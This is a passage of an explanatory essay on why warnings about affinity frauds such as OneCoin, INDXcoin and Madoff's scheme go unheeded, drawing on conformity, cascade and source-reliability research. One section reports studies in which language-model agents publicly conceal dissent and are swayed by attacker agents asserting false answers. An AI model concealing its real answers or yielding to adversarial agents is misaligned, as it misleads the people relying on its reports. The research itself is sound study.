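Other recruiters learned the truth and kept quiet. The BBC's reporters met Prudence, a nurse in Uganda who had sold OneCoin to farmers at harvest time. She had stopped recruiting, but when her investors asked about their money she told them to wait, because she feared they would kill her. One of her recruits, Daniel, had persuaded his mother to invest the roughly £3,000 the family had saved for a maize store, overriding her doubts. When the reporters visited in 2019, he still had not plainly told her that the money was gone.

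Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned consumers about OneCoin in September 2016 and took the notice down less than a year later, saying it had been up long enough. Promoters then presented the removal as official approval. WinCapita's members had similarly taken the Finnish authorities' silence as a sign of approval.

### OneCoin in Samoan churches

OneCoin reached many Samoans through two churches with branches in Samoa, New Zealand and Australia. Christianity Today reported that a pastor at one of them acknowledged that about 500 members had invested and said he had helped those who wanted to. Both churches deny wrongdoing.

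The Central Bank of Samoa warned that OneCoin was very likely a pyramid scheme. So many people still wanted to send money abroad for it that in 2018 the bank ordered financial institutions to block the payments, according to the Samoa Observer.

In 2019 Samoa's central bank published a summary of a report by the New Zealand police's financial intelligence unit. The summary, reprinted in interest.co.nz's *Central Bank of Samoa warns of 'Hybrid Ponzi-Pyramid Scheme' involving cryptocurrency OneCoin*, includes the unit's opinion that public education "would be futile because the Church Ministers are the promoters" and congregations would follow them. Christianity Today misattributes the remark to the central bank.

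The unit had reason to doubt that an official notice could compete with a church minister's influence. But ministers could still respond to a rule. Representatives of the church where the 500 members had invested say they stopped facilitating OneCoin presentations when the ban came in. The ban did not apply across the border, and the New Zealand unit believed OneCoin had responded by using New Zealand's banks. It estimated that NZ$3.5 million had left the country.

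### INDXcoin: doubts that went to the founder

Members of INDXcoin raised objections, but mostly with Eli Regalado, who was selling it. He disregarded warnings from the consultant and the adviser. An investor named Roger Gauthier also asked him whether he had set money aside for people who wanted to cash out. Regalado said no, which Gauthier later called "my first flag of warning". Gauthier had referred other people to the coin. Type Investigations interviewed 20 investors, and its account mentions no member who took such doubts directly to the others.

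During a live YouTube update in November 2022, shortly after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, two viewers asked about INDXcoin's reserves. Regalado replied that "there isn't going to be some FTX meltdown". Anyone else watching heard the viewers' doubt together with a reassurance from the man they had already trusted with their money.

### Madoff and the outsider with the numbers

Bernard Madoff's fraud also began among family and friends. It spread by word of mouth through Jewish groups, wealthy individuals and charities, and later through investment firms that earned large fees for sending him clients.

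Harry Markopolos was outside that circle. His employer, a competing firm, had asked him to match Madoff's returns, and he concluded that no honest strategy could produce them. He argued, among other things, that the stock options market was too small for the trades Madoff claimed to be making. He took his analysis to the SEC years before Madoff was caught, as Kroll's *But How Could They Do That to Us?* notes.

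Markopolos had strong evidence, risked no friendships among the investors, and took his warnings to an agency with the power to act. The SEC still failed to uncover the fraud after six substantive complaints, some of them from Markopolos. Its examiners had too little experience in options trading to test his argument, and Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock market, intimidated them. Madoff's reputation influenced professional investigators much as a minister's reputation influences a congregation.

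### What ended the schemes

None of these warnings brought a scheme down.

| Scheme | Who warned | Evidence | Whom they told | Effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinCapita | A television journalist | Doubts about the source of the profits | The Finnish public | Many members grew more confident | The founder fled and shut the website in March 2008 |
| OneCoin | Jen McAdam | A leader's admission that there was no blockchain | Other investors and the public | A legal threat, while sales went on | Withdrawals stopped in early 2017 and the founder vanished that October, but promoters were still selling in 2019 |
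| INDXcoin | Investors and an adviser | Too little money behind the coin | Mostly the founder | He kept selling | The exchange ran out of cash in April 2023 |
| Madoff | Harry Markopolos | Returns that no honest strategy could produce | The SEC | No effective action | Withdrawal requests in the 2008 financial crisis exhausted the cash |

INDXcoin failed within a day of its holders being allowed to sell. Regalado and his wife opened an exchange on 11 April 2023 with $30,000 to pay sellers and added $100,000 that afternoon. Buying back every coin would have taken more than $300 million. The money was gone by evening, and they suspended sales the next day. Jose Bonilla said that was when "we saw that we could be in trouble."

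Deason and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. The SEC tended to file more Ponzi cases in quarters when the stock market did badly, though the correlation was modest (-0.284). Investors who need cash in a downturn ask for their money back, which exposes the shortage. Regulators may also file more cases because their budgets grow after a crash.

A halt in withdrawals is more persuasive than a warning because members can confirm it by asking for their own money, but it comes very late and does not convince everyone. WinCapita's account held 4.8 million euros when its founder, Kailajärvi, fled. Even after he had fled and the website had gone, several members told the police that they did not accept that the club had been a fraud.

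## The pull of a unanimous group, and doubts that stay private

When someone begins to doubt a scheme like WinCapita or BG Wealth, the people they would normally ask have often joined already, and all of them give the same answer. Since the early 1950s, psychologists have studied how people respond to a unanimous group, mostly with questions that have an obvious right answer. Economists have studied how such a group comes to agree, which can happen even when nobody is lying or foolish.

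### Asch's line experiments

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, published the best-known experiments between 1951 and 1956. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a classroom in which seven to nine male students said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one had agreed beforehand to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds, choosing a line that was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. The one real subject sat next to last, so he heard almost everyone else before he answered.

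The 123 subjects gave wrong answers 36.8 percent of the time on those 12 rounds, while students who judged the lines without hearing a group erred less than 1 percent of the time. Asch wrote in his fuller account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), that he had told the actors not to argue with the subject, look straight at him or feign surprise. A family defending its savings usually puts more pressure on a doubter than that.

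Although a unanimous group had just given a wrong answer, 63.2 percent of the subjects' answers were correct. About three-quarters of the 123 subjects gave in at least once, but only 6 gave in every time. Textbooks often present this result as proof that people give in to groups. Griggs reviewed 20 introductory textbooks and found only one that reported that most answers defied the majority, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. A wrong answer had no consequences for the subjects, and the next round came about a minute later, whereas someone who goes along with relatives once and transfers money may never get it back.

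Asch interviewed every subject afterwards. Some had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right", which is informational influence. Others had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results, or had thought the disagreement revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide, which is closer to normative influence. Many had suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first person to answer, or had been fooled by an optical illusion, but went along anyway. Everyone who gave in underestimated how often they had done so.

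### An ally, and answers on paper

Asch then varied the conditions.

| What the subject faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No group | Under 1% |
| One person who contradicted him | 3.6% |
| Two people | 13.6% |
| Three people | 31.8% |
| Fifteen people | 31.2% |
| A wrong majority and one ally who answered correctly | About a quarter as many as without the ally |
| A wrong majority and one dissenter who was even further off | 9% |
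| A wrong majority, with the subject writing his answers down | 12.5% |

Three people exerted about as much pressure as fifteen. A doubter whose parents and brother have all invested may therefore feel nearly as much pressure as they would from a much larger group. A fraudster needs to invent only a few group members to put similar pressure on a lone recruit.

Breaking the unanimity mattered much more than the size of the group, and the dissenter did not have to be right. When one actor chose a worse line than the majority did, subjects gave the wrong answer only 9 percent of the time. This suggests that a relative who objects to a scheme for a bad reason, such as a dislike of computers, can still make it easier for someone with a good reason to speak.

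Losing an ally undid much of the benefit. In one version, an actor answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the subjects' errors rose abruptly to about the level of those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. In another version, the whole group answered correctly at first, then switched to wrong answers one by one. Subjects were almost always independent as long as anybody remained on their side, and began to yield when they were alone. The last sceptic in a family whose members join a scheme one by one is in a similar position. Asch's majority were acting, so the experiments cannot show whether a dissenter who held firm would have won over a group that sincerely disagreed.

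Written answers partly separate the two kinds of influence. Deutsch and Gerard expected normative influence to weaken when nobody could tell who had given an answer. Asch had 14 subjects arrive "late" and write their answers down while the others spoke aloud. Their error rate was 12.5 percent, about a third of the usual one, and none of them followed the majority to its most extreme errors. This is consistent with many of the usual errors being public shows of agreement. But the sample was small, and all but one of the subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. The remaining errors may therefore reflect some social pressure as well as real doubt about the lines.

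### Replications, money and friends

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. It tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people are expected to put the goals of a family or community before their own.

This is weak evidence about why Tongan or Samoan churches were vulnerable. Fiji was the only Pacific island nation among the 17 countries, and an experimenter there found more conformity than Asch had. A study of students in Zaire found no more conformity than a comparable American study, although Zairian culture placed a high value on following group norms. Nearly all the participants were students, and the comparison is between countries, so it does not predict what a particular congregation will do. Affinity frauds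 have also succeeded among Finns and Americans.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern, with five actors and one genuine subject in each group. They analysed 202 subjects and found that small payments for correct answers reduced conformity but did not end it. When the group was wrong, subjects who received a flat fee were wrong 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who also earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

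An investor has far more than a franc at stake, but higher stakes may not make people more independent. In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader review, Baron and colleagues offered $20 to the best performers in an eyewitness task. The money roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The study was small, but the result makes sense, because people who badly want the right answer and cannot find it themselves have more reason to rely on others. Most people would find it much harder to judge a trading platform than to compare two lines.

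Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects political questions that have no correct answer. When the actors all agreed that Swiss citizens should have more liberties, 81 percent of subjects agreed, compared with 33 percent when the actors all disagreed. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

It is unclear whether friends exert more pressure than strangers. In Japan, Williams and Sogon found much more conformity among friends, but Matsuda did not find the differences he expected when he varied the relationship, as Bond and Smith report. Asch's subjects at one small private college often knew the actors, and some were friends. They seemed the most troubled by the disagreement, yet they erred 33.4 percent of the time, slightly less than students at the other two institutions, though the difference was not statistically significant. Friends may be harder to contradict,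 but they may also forgive a contradiction more easily, and these experiments do not show which matters more when a relative is selling an investment.

### How sensible people follow one another into a mistake

Some of Asch's subjects suspected that the group was following the first person to speak. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modelled this behaviour and called it an informational cascade. People in a cascade ignore what they know themselves and copy earlier decisions, because those seem to be better evidence.

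Suppose members of a congregation decide one after another whether to join a fraudulent scheme. At the start, each thinks it is equally likely to be sound or fraudulent. Each looks into it privately and reaches the right conclusion two times in three. Everyone can see who has joined, but not what anyone found. People whose evidence is evenly balanced decide by tossing a coin.

Ana decides first and has only her own finding to go on. One time in three it is wrong, and she joins.

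Ben sees that Ana has joined and infers that she found the scheme sound. One time in three, his own finding is also wrong, and he joins. Two times in three, he finds a fraud, which cancels Ana's finding, so he tosses a coin to decide. So if Ana has joined, Ben joins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The probability that both choose wrongly is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.

Cara looks into the scheme next and correctly finds that it is a fraud, but she also considers that Ana and Ben both joined. The probability of both joining would be 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9 if the scheme were sound and 2/9 if it were a fraud, so their joining favours the scheme by 5 to 2. Her own finding favours fraud by 2 to 1. Together these give odds of 5 to 4 that the scheme is sound, so Cara joins.

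David can work out that Cara would have joined no matter what she had found, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was in, and he joins too. So does everyone after him, even if every one of them has privately found a fraud.

When Ana and Ben make different choices, their findings cancel and the next person starts afresh. The congregation has a 2/7 (29 percent) chance of ending up in the wrong cascade, only slightly better than the 33 percent chance that one person would be wrong alone. If 21 members had instead written down their findings and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong about 6 percent of the time. The congregation had enough information to reject the fraud, but its members kept most of it to themselves.

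Such a cascade should be easy to break. Even after 100 people have joined, their decisions together give a likelihood ratio of only 5/2, because only the first two carried any information. A warning from the cousin described earlier, who objects to frauds three times as often as to sound investments, would outweigh that for a member with no finding of their own. Members like Cara, who already had private reasons for doubt, would need even less. The Tongan central bank's notice should have been more than enough.

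### Twenty endorsements from one dashboard

One reason warnings don't work this well may be that members count each person who has joined as new evidence. Suppose a member starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a scheme is sound, because its promised returns are so high. Twenty relatives then say it works, and each endorsement has a modest likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the scheme.

If the relatives had each investigated separately, their ratios would multiply to 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300. The odds in favour of the scheme would rise to about 370 to 1. A warning with a ratio of 3 against the scheme would only lower them to about 123 to 1, so the member would be right to ignore it.

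But if all twenty relatives rely on the same dashboard, which shows each of them a rising balance, they have one piece of evidence between them, and their combined ratio is 1.5. The odds rise to 1 to 6, a probability of 14 percent, and the warning then lowers that to about 5 percent. BG Wealth's members were in this position, because their relatives had all seen the same app. If the operators can set the dashboard to any figure, the ratio may be only 1, in which case the endorsements provide no evidence.

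People are bad at noticing when several reports repeat the same information. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) by paying participants to estimate an unknown number from several imperfect readings. Some participants saw four independent readings. Others saw one of these readings and three averages, each combining that reading with a different one of the other three.

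Suppose the readings are 100, 40, 40 and 40, which average 55. Someone in the second group would see 100 and then three messages of 70. Because they know how the messages were made, they can work backwards to the three 40s and also arrive at 55. Someone who simply averages the four figures gets 77.5, because the reading of 100 is included in all four.

Enke and Zimmermann found that many participants made this mistake, although some corrected for the repetition. Most could do the arithmetic. The difficulty was noticing that the messages overlapped, and their estimates improved a good deal when the experimenters drew their attention to the underlying readings. Real investors have a harder task because nobody tells them that the testimonials overlap, and some of their relatives may not know it either.

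A warner can ask, "You have twenty relatives in it, but have any of them seen anything except the app?" This questions the evidence without accusing any relative of lying. Jen McAdam's question to her leaders about the OneCoin blockchain worked in a similar way, because the scheme's own reports could not settle it.

### Doubts that stay private

Members of a group also have to guess what the others think. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members privately reject a belief or norm but go along with it because each assumes that the others accept it. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller showed that American students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with campus drinking. YS (2026) cites this and similar findings on classrooms, workplaces and climate policy in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*. YS also notes that researchers have quickly changed people's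 behaviour just by telling them what others privately thought.

People make this mistake because they know why they themselves are silent but have to guess why others are. Suppose a member thinks a cousin is as likely to doubt the scheme as to believe in it, and the cousin says nothing against it. If the member assumes that doubters speak up 80 percent of the time, the chance that the cousin is a doubter falls to 17 percent. If doubters in fact speak up only 10 percent of the time, the chance is still 47 percent, so the cousin's silence is almost no evidence of belief.

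It is also rational for each doubter to let somebody else go first, because the person who speaks has to face the quarrel, while everyone who gets out in time benefits. Suppose nine members of a chat group have doubts. Two of them would speak up if one other person already had, one would wait for two others, one for three, and so on up to eight. In that case, nobody speaks. If one of the two most willing members went first, the other eight would follow in turn, and the group would learn how many of its members had doubts. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this kind of reasoning in 1978 to explain why nearly identical crowds can behave very differently.

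Doubters can also protect themselves by quietly taking their money out. While a Ponzi scheme is still paying, this reassures the other investors instead of warning them, because they see one more successful withdrawal.

INDXcoin's investors took their doubts mostly to its founder, so a worried investor had little way of learning that others were worried too. It is unclear how many BG Wealth members had private doubts, because nobody surveyed them while it was running, and people who have lost money may later remember more doubt than they had.

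### Language-model groups that answer twice

It is hard to record what people in a real group privately think without changing how they behave, so several research teams have used language models instead. They set up groups of "agents", copies of a model that exchange messages, and ask each agent for an answer the others will not see.

YS ran groups of 20 agents through 100 discussions of a contested norm, such as a rule that everyone must work in the office. YS gave 16 of the 20 a private objection and told them they wanted to fit in. Between 64 and 94 percent of the objectors' public statements were supportive or neutral, depending on which of eight models supplied the agents. Conformity was highest, at 96 percent, when the topic was social relationships.

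YS then had one participant object openly and ask whether anyone else felt the same way. Open opposition then rose greatly in 48 percent of discussions with GPT-4o, but in at most 26 percent with each of the other seven models, and in none with one of them. Some of the conformity came from the instructions, which included a wish to fit in and a hint that others approved. Without these, conformity fell to between 52 and 92 percent. The scoring also counted neutral remarks as conformity.

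*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out when a small minority with the right answer can grow. In its model, nearly everyone starts out wrong, so an agent with the right answer always sees a majority against it. With probability c, the agent withholds its answer and repeats the majority's. If it does, it then adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. The minority therefore loses a share c × a of its members in each round.

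Otherwise, the agent states its own answer, and this can lead others to reconsider, though seeing the majority can also lead the agent itself to reconsider. Mansuri and colleagues write γ for the net gain in correct agents from each one that speaks. It equals ρ(2r − 1), where ρ is how readily agents reconsider when they see disagreement and r is the probability that they end up with the right answer when they do. The minority gains a share (1 − c) × γ in each round, so it grows when

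(1 − c) × γ > c × a, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a)

If a is 0.5, ρ is 1 and r is 0.8, then γ is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 55 percent. The correct minority grows by 16 percent a round when agents withhold their dissent 40 percent of the time, and shrinks by 17 percent a round when they withhold it 70 percent of the time.

If people who reconsider are as likely to end up wrong as right (r = 0.5), then γ is zero and the minority cannot grow, even if everyone in it is completely frank. A group with no way to check an investment may be close to this.

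Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models with puzzles in which each agent held different clues and only the combined clues gave the answer. Discussion helped less the further a group's rate of withholding dissent exceeded its threshold. Instructions to be honest reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. The pattern held on two of three further sets of problems and was unclear on the third. When the experimenters forced agents always to withhold dissent, the benefit of discussion nearly vanished. Forbidding them to withhold it helped only one of the four language models tested, because the other three already gave the same answer in public as in private.

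The formula also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start. The extra recoveries occurred when the hidden clues came out in discussion, which the formula leaves out. This suggests that doubters help more by giving their reasons than by only saying they have doubts.

Silence in a group can hide belief as well as doubt. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, put ten agents in a chat about a factual question and had up to three of them, the attackers, keep asserting the same false answer. The share of ordinary agents that finished with the false answer was 0.6 percent with no attackers, 44.8 percent with one and 60.5 percent with three. In the three-attacker chats, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6 percent of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent, so someone reading the chat would have thought the group much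 more sceptical than it was.

Agents that still gave the right answer in private contradicted the false one in only 61.9 percent of their turns. The ordinary agents also influenced one another. An agent's chance of switching to the false answer in a given round was 9 percent when no other ordinary agent had switched and 66 percent when at least five had, although those who switched had all got the answer from the same three attackers. This resembles the mistake of treating twenty endorsements as independent when they all come from one dashboard.

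Agents that publicly endorsed the false answer were also much more likely to give it privately afterwards. To ensure the endorsement came before the switch, Huang and colleagues looked at agents that spoke first in a round. Of those that had given the right answer privately, 27.8 percent switched after endorsing the false answer, compared with 1.8 percent after contradicting it. Going along with a group may change what an agent later answers, or the agents that went along may already have been wavering.

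These studies are weak evidence about families and churches. A language model's private answer is its response to a different prompt, and Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that it reveals a belief. The agents had no savings to lose or relatives to offend, and YS's objectors had been told what to object to. The results also vary greatly between models, so no single rate can be applied to people. YS points out that human groups sometimes abandon a false consensus suddenly, which most of these models hardly ever did. To find out whether a family is above or below Mansuri and colleagues' threshold, a researcher would have to ask its members privately what they thought of an investment and record what they told one another, all before anyone knew whether it was a fraud.

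## How listeners judge the person who warns

When a cousin finally says that the family's investment is a fraud, the family has to judge the cousin as well as the investment. In the earlier calculation of how far a warning should move a listener, the listener knew that the cousin objected to 60 percent of frauds and 20 percent of sound investments. Most listeners have only a rough idea of how reliable a relative is, and a surprising warning can change that idea.

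### Updating on the claim and the speaker at once

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann worked out how a scientist should interpret readings from an instrument that may be faulty. They assumed that a reliable instrument always gives a correct reading, and that an unreliable one gives a positive reading with a fixed probability, whatever the truth is. Psychologists, including Ulrike Hahn, have since applied the model to human speakers.

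Suppose a listener in a family thinks a scheme has a 5 percent chance of being a fraud, and that the relative who might warn about it has a 60 percent chance of being reliable. A reliable relative objects if the scheme is a fraud and never otherwise. An unreliable one objects half the time, whether or not it is a fraud. The scheme may be a fraud or not, and the relative may be reliable or not, so there are four possible situations.

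| Scheme | Warner | Probability | Chance of a warning | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Reliable | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Fraud | Unreliable | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Sound | Reliable | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | Unreliable | 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

The last column adds up to 0.23, the total probability of hearing a warning. After a warning, the probability of fraud is (0.03 + 0.01) / 0.23, or about 17 percent. The probability that the warner is reliable is 0.03 / 0.23, or about 13 percent, down from 60 percent.

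The listener now thinks fraud is more than three times as likely as before and has lost most of their trust in the cousin. Both changes are correct. In 19 of every 23 such cases, an unreliable person is objecting to a sound scheme.

The likelihood ratio of a warning is (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a), which is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, in this example. A second warning multiplies the odds by 4 again if it comes from someone with the same standing who looked into the scheme independently. A repeat warning from the cousin has a smaller effect.

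| Warnings | Fraud, if different people warn | Trust in the first warner | Fraud, if one person repeats the warning | Trust in that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| 1 | 17% | 13% | 17% | 13% |
| 2 | 46% | 34% | 27% | 23% |
| 3 | 77% | 58% | 41% | 38% |

Two people can both be wrong about a sound scheme only if both are unreliable and both happen to object, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 4 percent. One person can be wrong twice if that person is unreliable and happens to object both times, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percent.

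Even 27 percent is probably too high, because it assumes that an unreliable person decides afresh each time. Someone who has taken a position in front of the family will usually stick to it. If the cousin would repeat the warning whether or not it was true, the repetition is no further evidence, and the probability of fraud stays at 17 percent.

Bovens and Hartmann found an exception to the rule that a warning from a second person is stronger evidence than a repeated warning from the first. If r is the probability that a source is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable source would give the warning anyway, repetition is stronger evidence when (1 − r)(1 − a) is more than one half. Suppose the family trusts an uncle only 30 percent, but an unreliable uncle would object just 10 percent of the time. Two warnings from him raise the probability of fraud from 5 to about 70 percent,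 while one warning each from two such uncles raises it to about 60 percent. A man who hardly ever objects and now objects twice is probably not doing so at random. The exception requires the uncle to reconsider before he speaks again.

### Do people reason this way?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people judge speakers by how surprising their claims are. Participants rated the reliability of various people from 0 to 10, read a claim that each had made, and rated them again. For a severe cough, for example, a man named Michael recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium. Among 131 participants, unexpected claims lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points on average, and expected claims raised them by about 0.5. A repeat with 79 people recruited online confirmed the rise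 after expected claims, but the fall after unexpected ones was only 0.2 points and could have been due to chance.

Another of their experiments, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read that Michael had told somebody about the cough remedy and later told the same person that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. Across all the topics, participants rated the later claim 0.64 points more convincing when the earlier one had been expected. They did not know that the unexpected claims were false. A relative who makes a startling accusation may therefore lose credibility on related subjects before anyone can check the accusation.

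Collins and colleagues also compared reliable speakers with unreliable ones. Michael's endorsement made a claim more convincing when he was described as a clinical nurse specialist, but less convincing than no endorsement when he was described as a drug addict. Across the topics, unreliable speakers lowered belief by about 0.7 points in one sample and 1.7 in another.

Bovens and Hartmann's model does not allow for this, because an unreliable source in it leaves belief unchanged. A model by the philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere does, because a source in it can be worse than random, and a listener should then treat its report as evidence for the opposite. Suppose investors think a rival promoter attacks 60 percent of sound schemes but only 40 percent of frauds. The rival's warning would then lower their estimate of the chance of fraud from 5 percent to about 3.4 percent. Family members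 seldom have such a bad reputation, and most families would see much less contrast between two cousins than between a nurse and a drug addict.

The recovery of trust shown in the table also has some experimental support. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, told 100 people that the British stock market had historically had a 5 percent chance of crashing in any six-month period. An economist then declared a crash certain. Participants then rated a crash as more likely and the economist as less reliable than before. After two more economists agreed, participants' trust in the first one rose again, even though that economist had added nothing.

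Participants then learned that all three economists had attended the same school and followed the same theories. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch's *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (2018), average belief in the crash fell from 65 percent to 55 if the school had a good reputation, and to 32 if it had a bad one, close to the 29 percent participants had started with. So a promoter who persuades investors that all the critics come from one disreputable source, such as a competitor or a jealous branch of the family, may discredit several warnings at once.

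### Pre-emptive discrediting

A promoter can teach people to distrust critics before any appear. Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two ways a community can lose touch with opposing views. Members of an epistemic bubble have not heard those views, perhaps by accident. Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust the people who hold them, whether or not they have heard the views yet. A Tongan investor who never saw the central bank's notice was in a bubble, and a cousin could have ended that by sending a link. But if a promoter had already told the investor that central banks attack anything that threatens them, the link might have made matters worse by seeming to confirm the prediction.

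Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group that marks outsiders as unreliable or dishonest, gives insiders extra credibility, and requires members to share certain core beliefs, including that outsiders deserve distrust. The OneCoin group that Jen McAdam joined had all these features. Its leader banned "negativity", so a member who voiced doubts stopped counting as an insider. Even so, an outsider eventually convinced McAdam.

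Nguyen compares this technique to the way cults isolate recruits, though some scholars of religion reject that account of cults. A milder version does not require insults. In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), the philosopher Endre Begby examines statements of the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". Someone who trusts a speaker about p normally also trusts that the speaker has weighed the evidence properly. If the speaker mentions q and still asserts p, the listener can conclude that the speaker has already taken q into account. When somebody else later brings up q, it seems to add nothing new.

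A promoter might say, "People will tell you it's a pyramid scheme. They said the same about Bitcoin." A listener who trusts the promoter now has a reason to ignore the next person who asks where the returns come from, even though the promoter has not explained it.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, pre-emptive discrediting lowers *r* if members come to believe that critics are ignorant or envious, and raises *a* if they come to believe that such people object to every opportunity. The replies that BG Wealth's promoters gave to critics would have done both, since "you don't understand crypto" attacks the critic's knowledge and "you're just negative" suggests that the critic would object to anything.

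Suppose the promoter has persuaded members that a critic has only a 30 percent chance of being reliable and that unreliable people warn 90 percent of the time. The probability of a warning is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 if the scheme is a fraud and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 if it is sound. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5, so one warning raises the probability of fraud only from 5 percent to about 7 percent. The probability that the critic is reliable falls from 30 percent to about 2 percent.

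Either change alone would have weakened the warning. The probability of fraud would have reached about 9 percent with trust at 30 percent and *a* still at 50 percent, and 12 percent with trust at 60 percent and *a* at 90 percent. The original listener needs three independent warners to think fraud more likely than not, while the listener the promoter has prepared needs eight. Few families have eight people who would each investigate a scheme and object to it.

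Distrusted critics can also weaken their case by adding to it. Bovens and Hartmann show that when a doubtful source confirms a second consequence of a hypothesis, confidence in the hypothesis can fall. Suppose half of all frauds and a tenth of sound schemes have an untraceable auditor, and the same proportions, independently, have an invented founder. If members give a critic a 30 percent chance of being reliable, a complaint about the auditor raises their estimate of the probability of fraud from 5 to 5.9 percent. A further complaint about the founder lowers it to 5.6 percent, because members become surer that the critic finds fault with everything.

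The drop is tiny, and if nearly all frauds had each flaw, say nine in ten, the second complaint would raise the probability instead. A warner whom the family distrusts is probably better off citing one damning fact than a long list of suspicious ones.

### Are such listeners irrational?

Begby argues that people in communities whose leading voices use pre-emption may have nothing wrong with their intellectual character. Nguyen holds that someone inside an echo chamber can follow good practices and be led further astray by them. Nobody can check everything personally, so everyone has to rely on people they trust to tell them who else deserves trust. In the example, the listener who moves from 5 percent to 7 has applied Bayes's rule correctly.

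Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that predicting disagreement gives a speaker no extra authority. He imagines asking a stranger for the time. If the stranger says it is 2 PM but adds that others may claim it is 4 PM, Butzer should trust the answer less than if the stranger had just said 2 PM. A law professor who predicts what others will say about a court ruling is different, because Butzer already has reason to think the professor knows more than most people who will disagree. Even then, he could not dismiss an equally eminent professor who took the other side. In his view, the prediction's force comes entirely from the listener's earlier reasons for trusting the speaker.

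Begby accepts that pre-emption would not work in a case like the stranger's, because the listener has no reason to think others would be wrong about the time or would want to mislead. He thinks it works best on subjects where people already expect opponents to be hostile. Cryptocurrency is one, since many sincere enthusiasts have heard relatives call it a scam.

Butzer's argument is stronger than Begby's when the scheme is a fraud. Begby suggests that a predicted warning has less effect because it is no longer surprising, but under Bayes's rule the effect depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is how much more likely critics are to attack a fraud than a sound scheme. A correct prediction that critics will appear changes that ratio only if it gives members a reason to think that critics attack sound schemes too. The promoter of a fraud can predict critics as accurately as the promoter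 of a sound scheme can.

The promoter's prediction may count against the scheme. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of fraudulent promoters warn members about critics, but only 10 percent of honest ones do. A listener who hears the promoter do this should raise the probability of fraud from 5 percent to 24 percent. If the listener still accepts the promoter's low opinion of critics, one warning then raises it to about 32 percent, compared with 17 percent for a listener who never heard the prediction. But if honest crypto promoters complain about sceptics as often as fraudulent ones do, the prediction is not evidence either way.

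Any fault lies in how the listener got the numbers. A son who has watched his father object to a mortgage, a pension and a savings account may reasonably put a, the chance that his father would object to a sound financial product, at 90 percent. A member who took that figure from a promoter has let someone with money at stake decide how much to trust the critics.

A church member may dismiss critics of a Ponzi scheme because a minister with a long record of honesty dismisses them. Madsen and colleagues treat trustworthiness and expertise as separate parts of reliability, since a carpenter may be honest and know about wood but still be no guide to neurosurgery. The minister's honesty is a good reason to believe that he means what he says about the critics, but a poor reason to believe that he can recognise a Ponzi scheme. Mistaking honesty for expertise is a common error that doesn't require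 stupidity or bad faith.

### Insiders, black sheep, rebels and messengers

People who hear a warning also like or dislike the person who gave it. Psychologists have studied four relevant reactions, and one looks much more encouraging for a family member than the other three.

One encouraging finding is the intergroup sensitivity effect, in which people take criticism of their group better from a fellow member than from an outsider. Australians who read negative remarks about Australia tolerated them surprisingly well from another Australian, but not from a foreigner. Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, ran three experiments to test how far concerns about group identity explain the difference. Rösler et al. (2021) link the effect to the unfavourable conclusions people draw about an outside critic.

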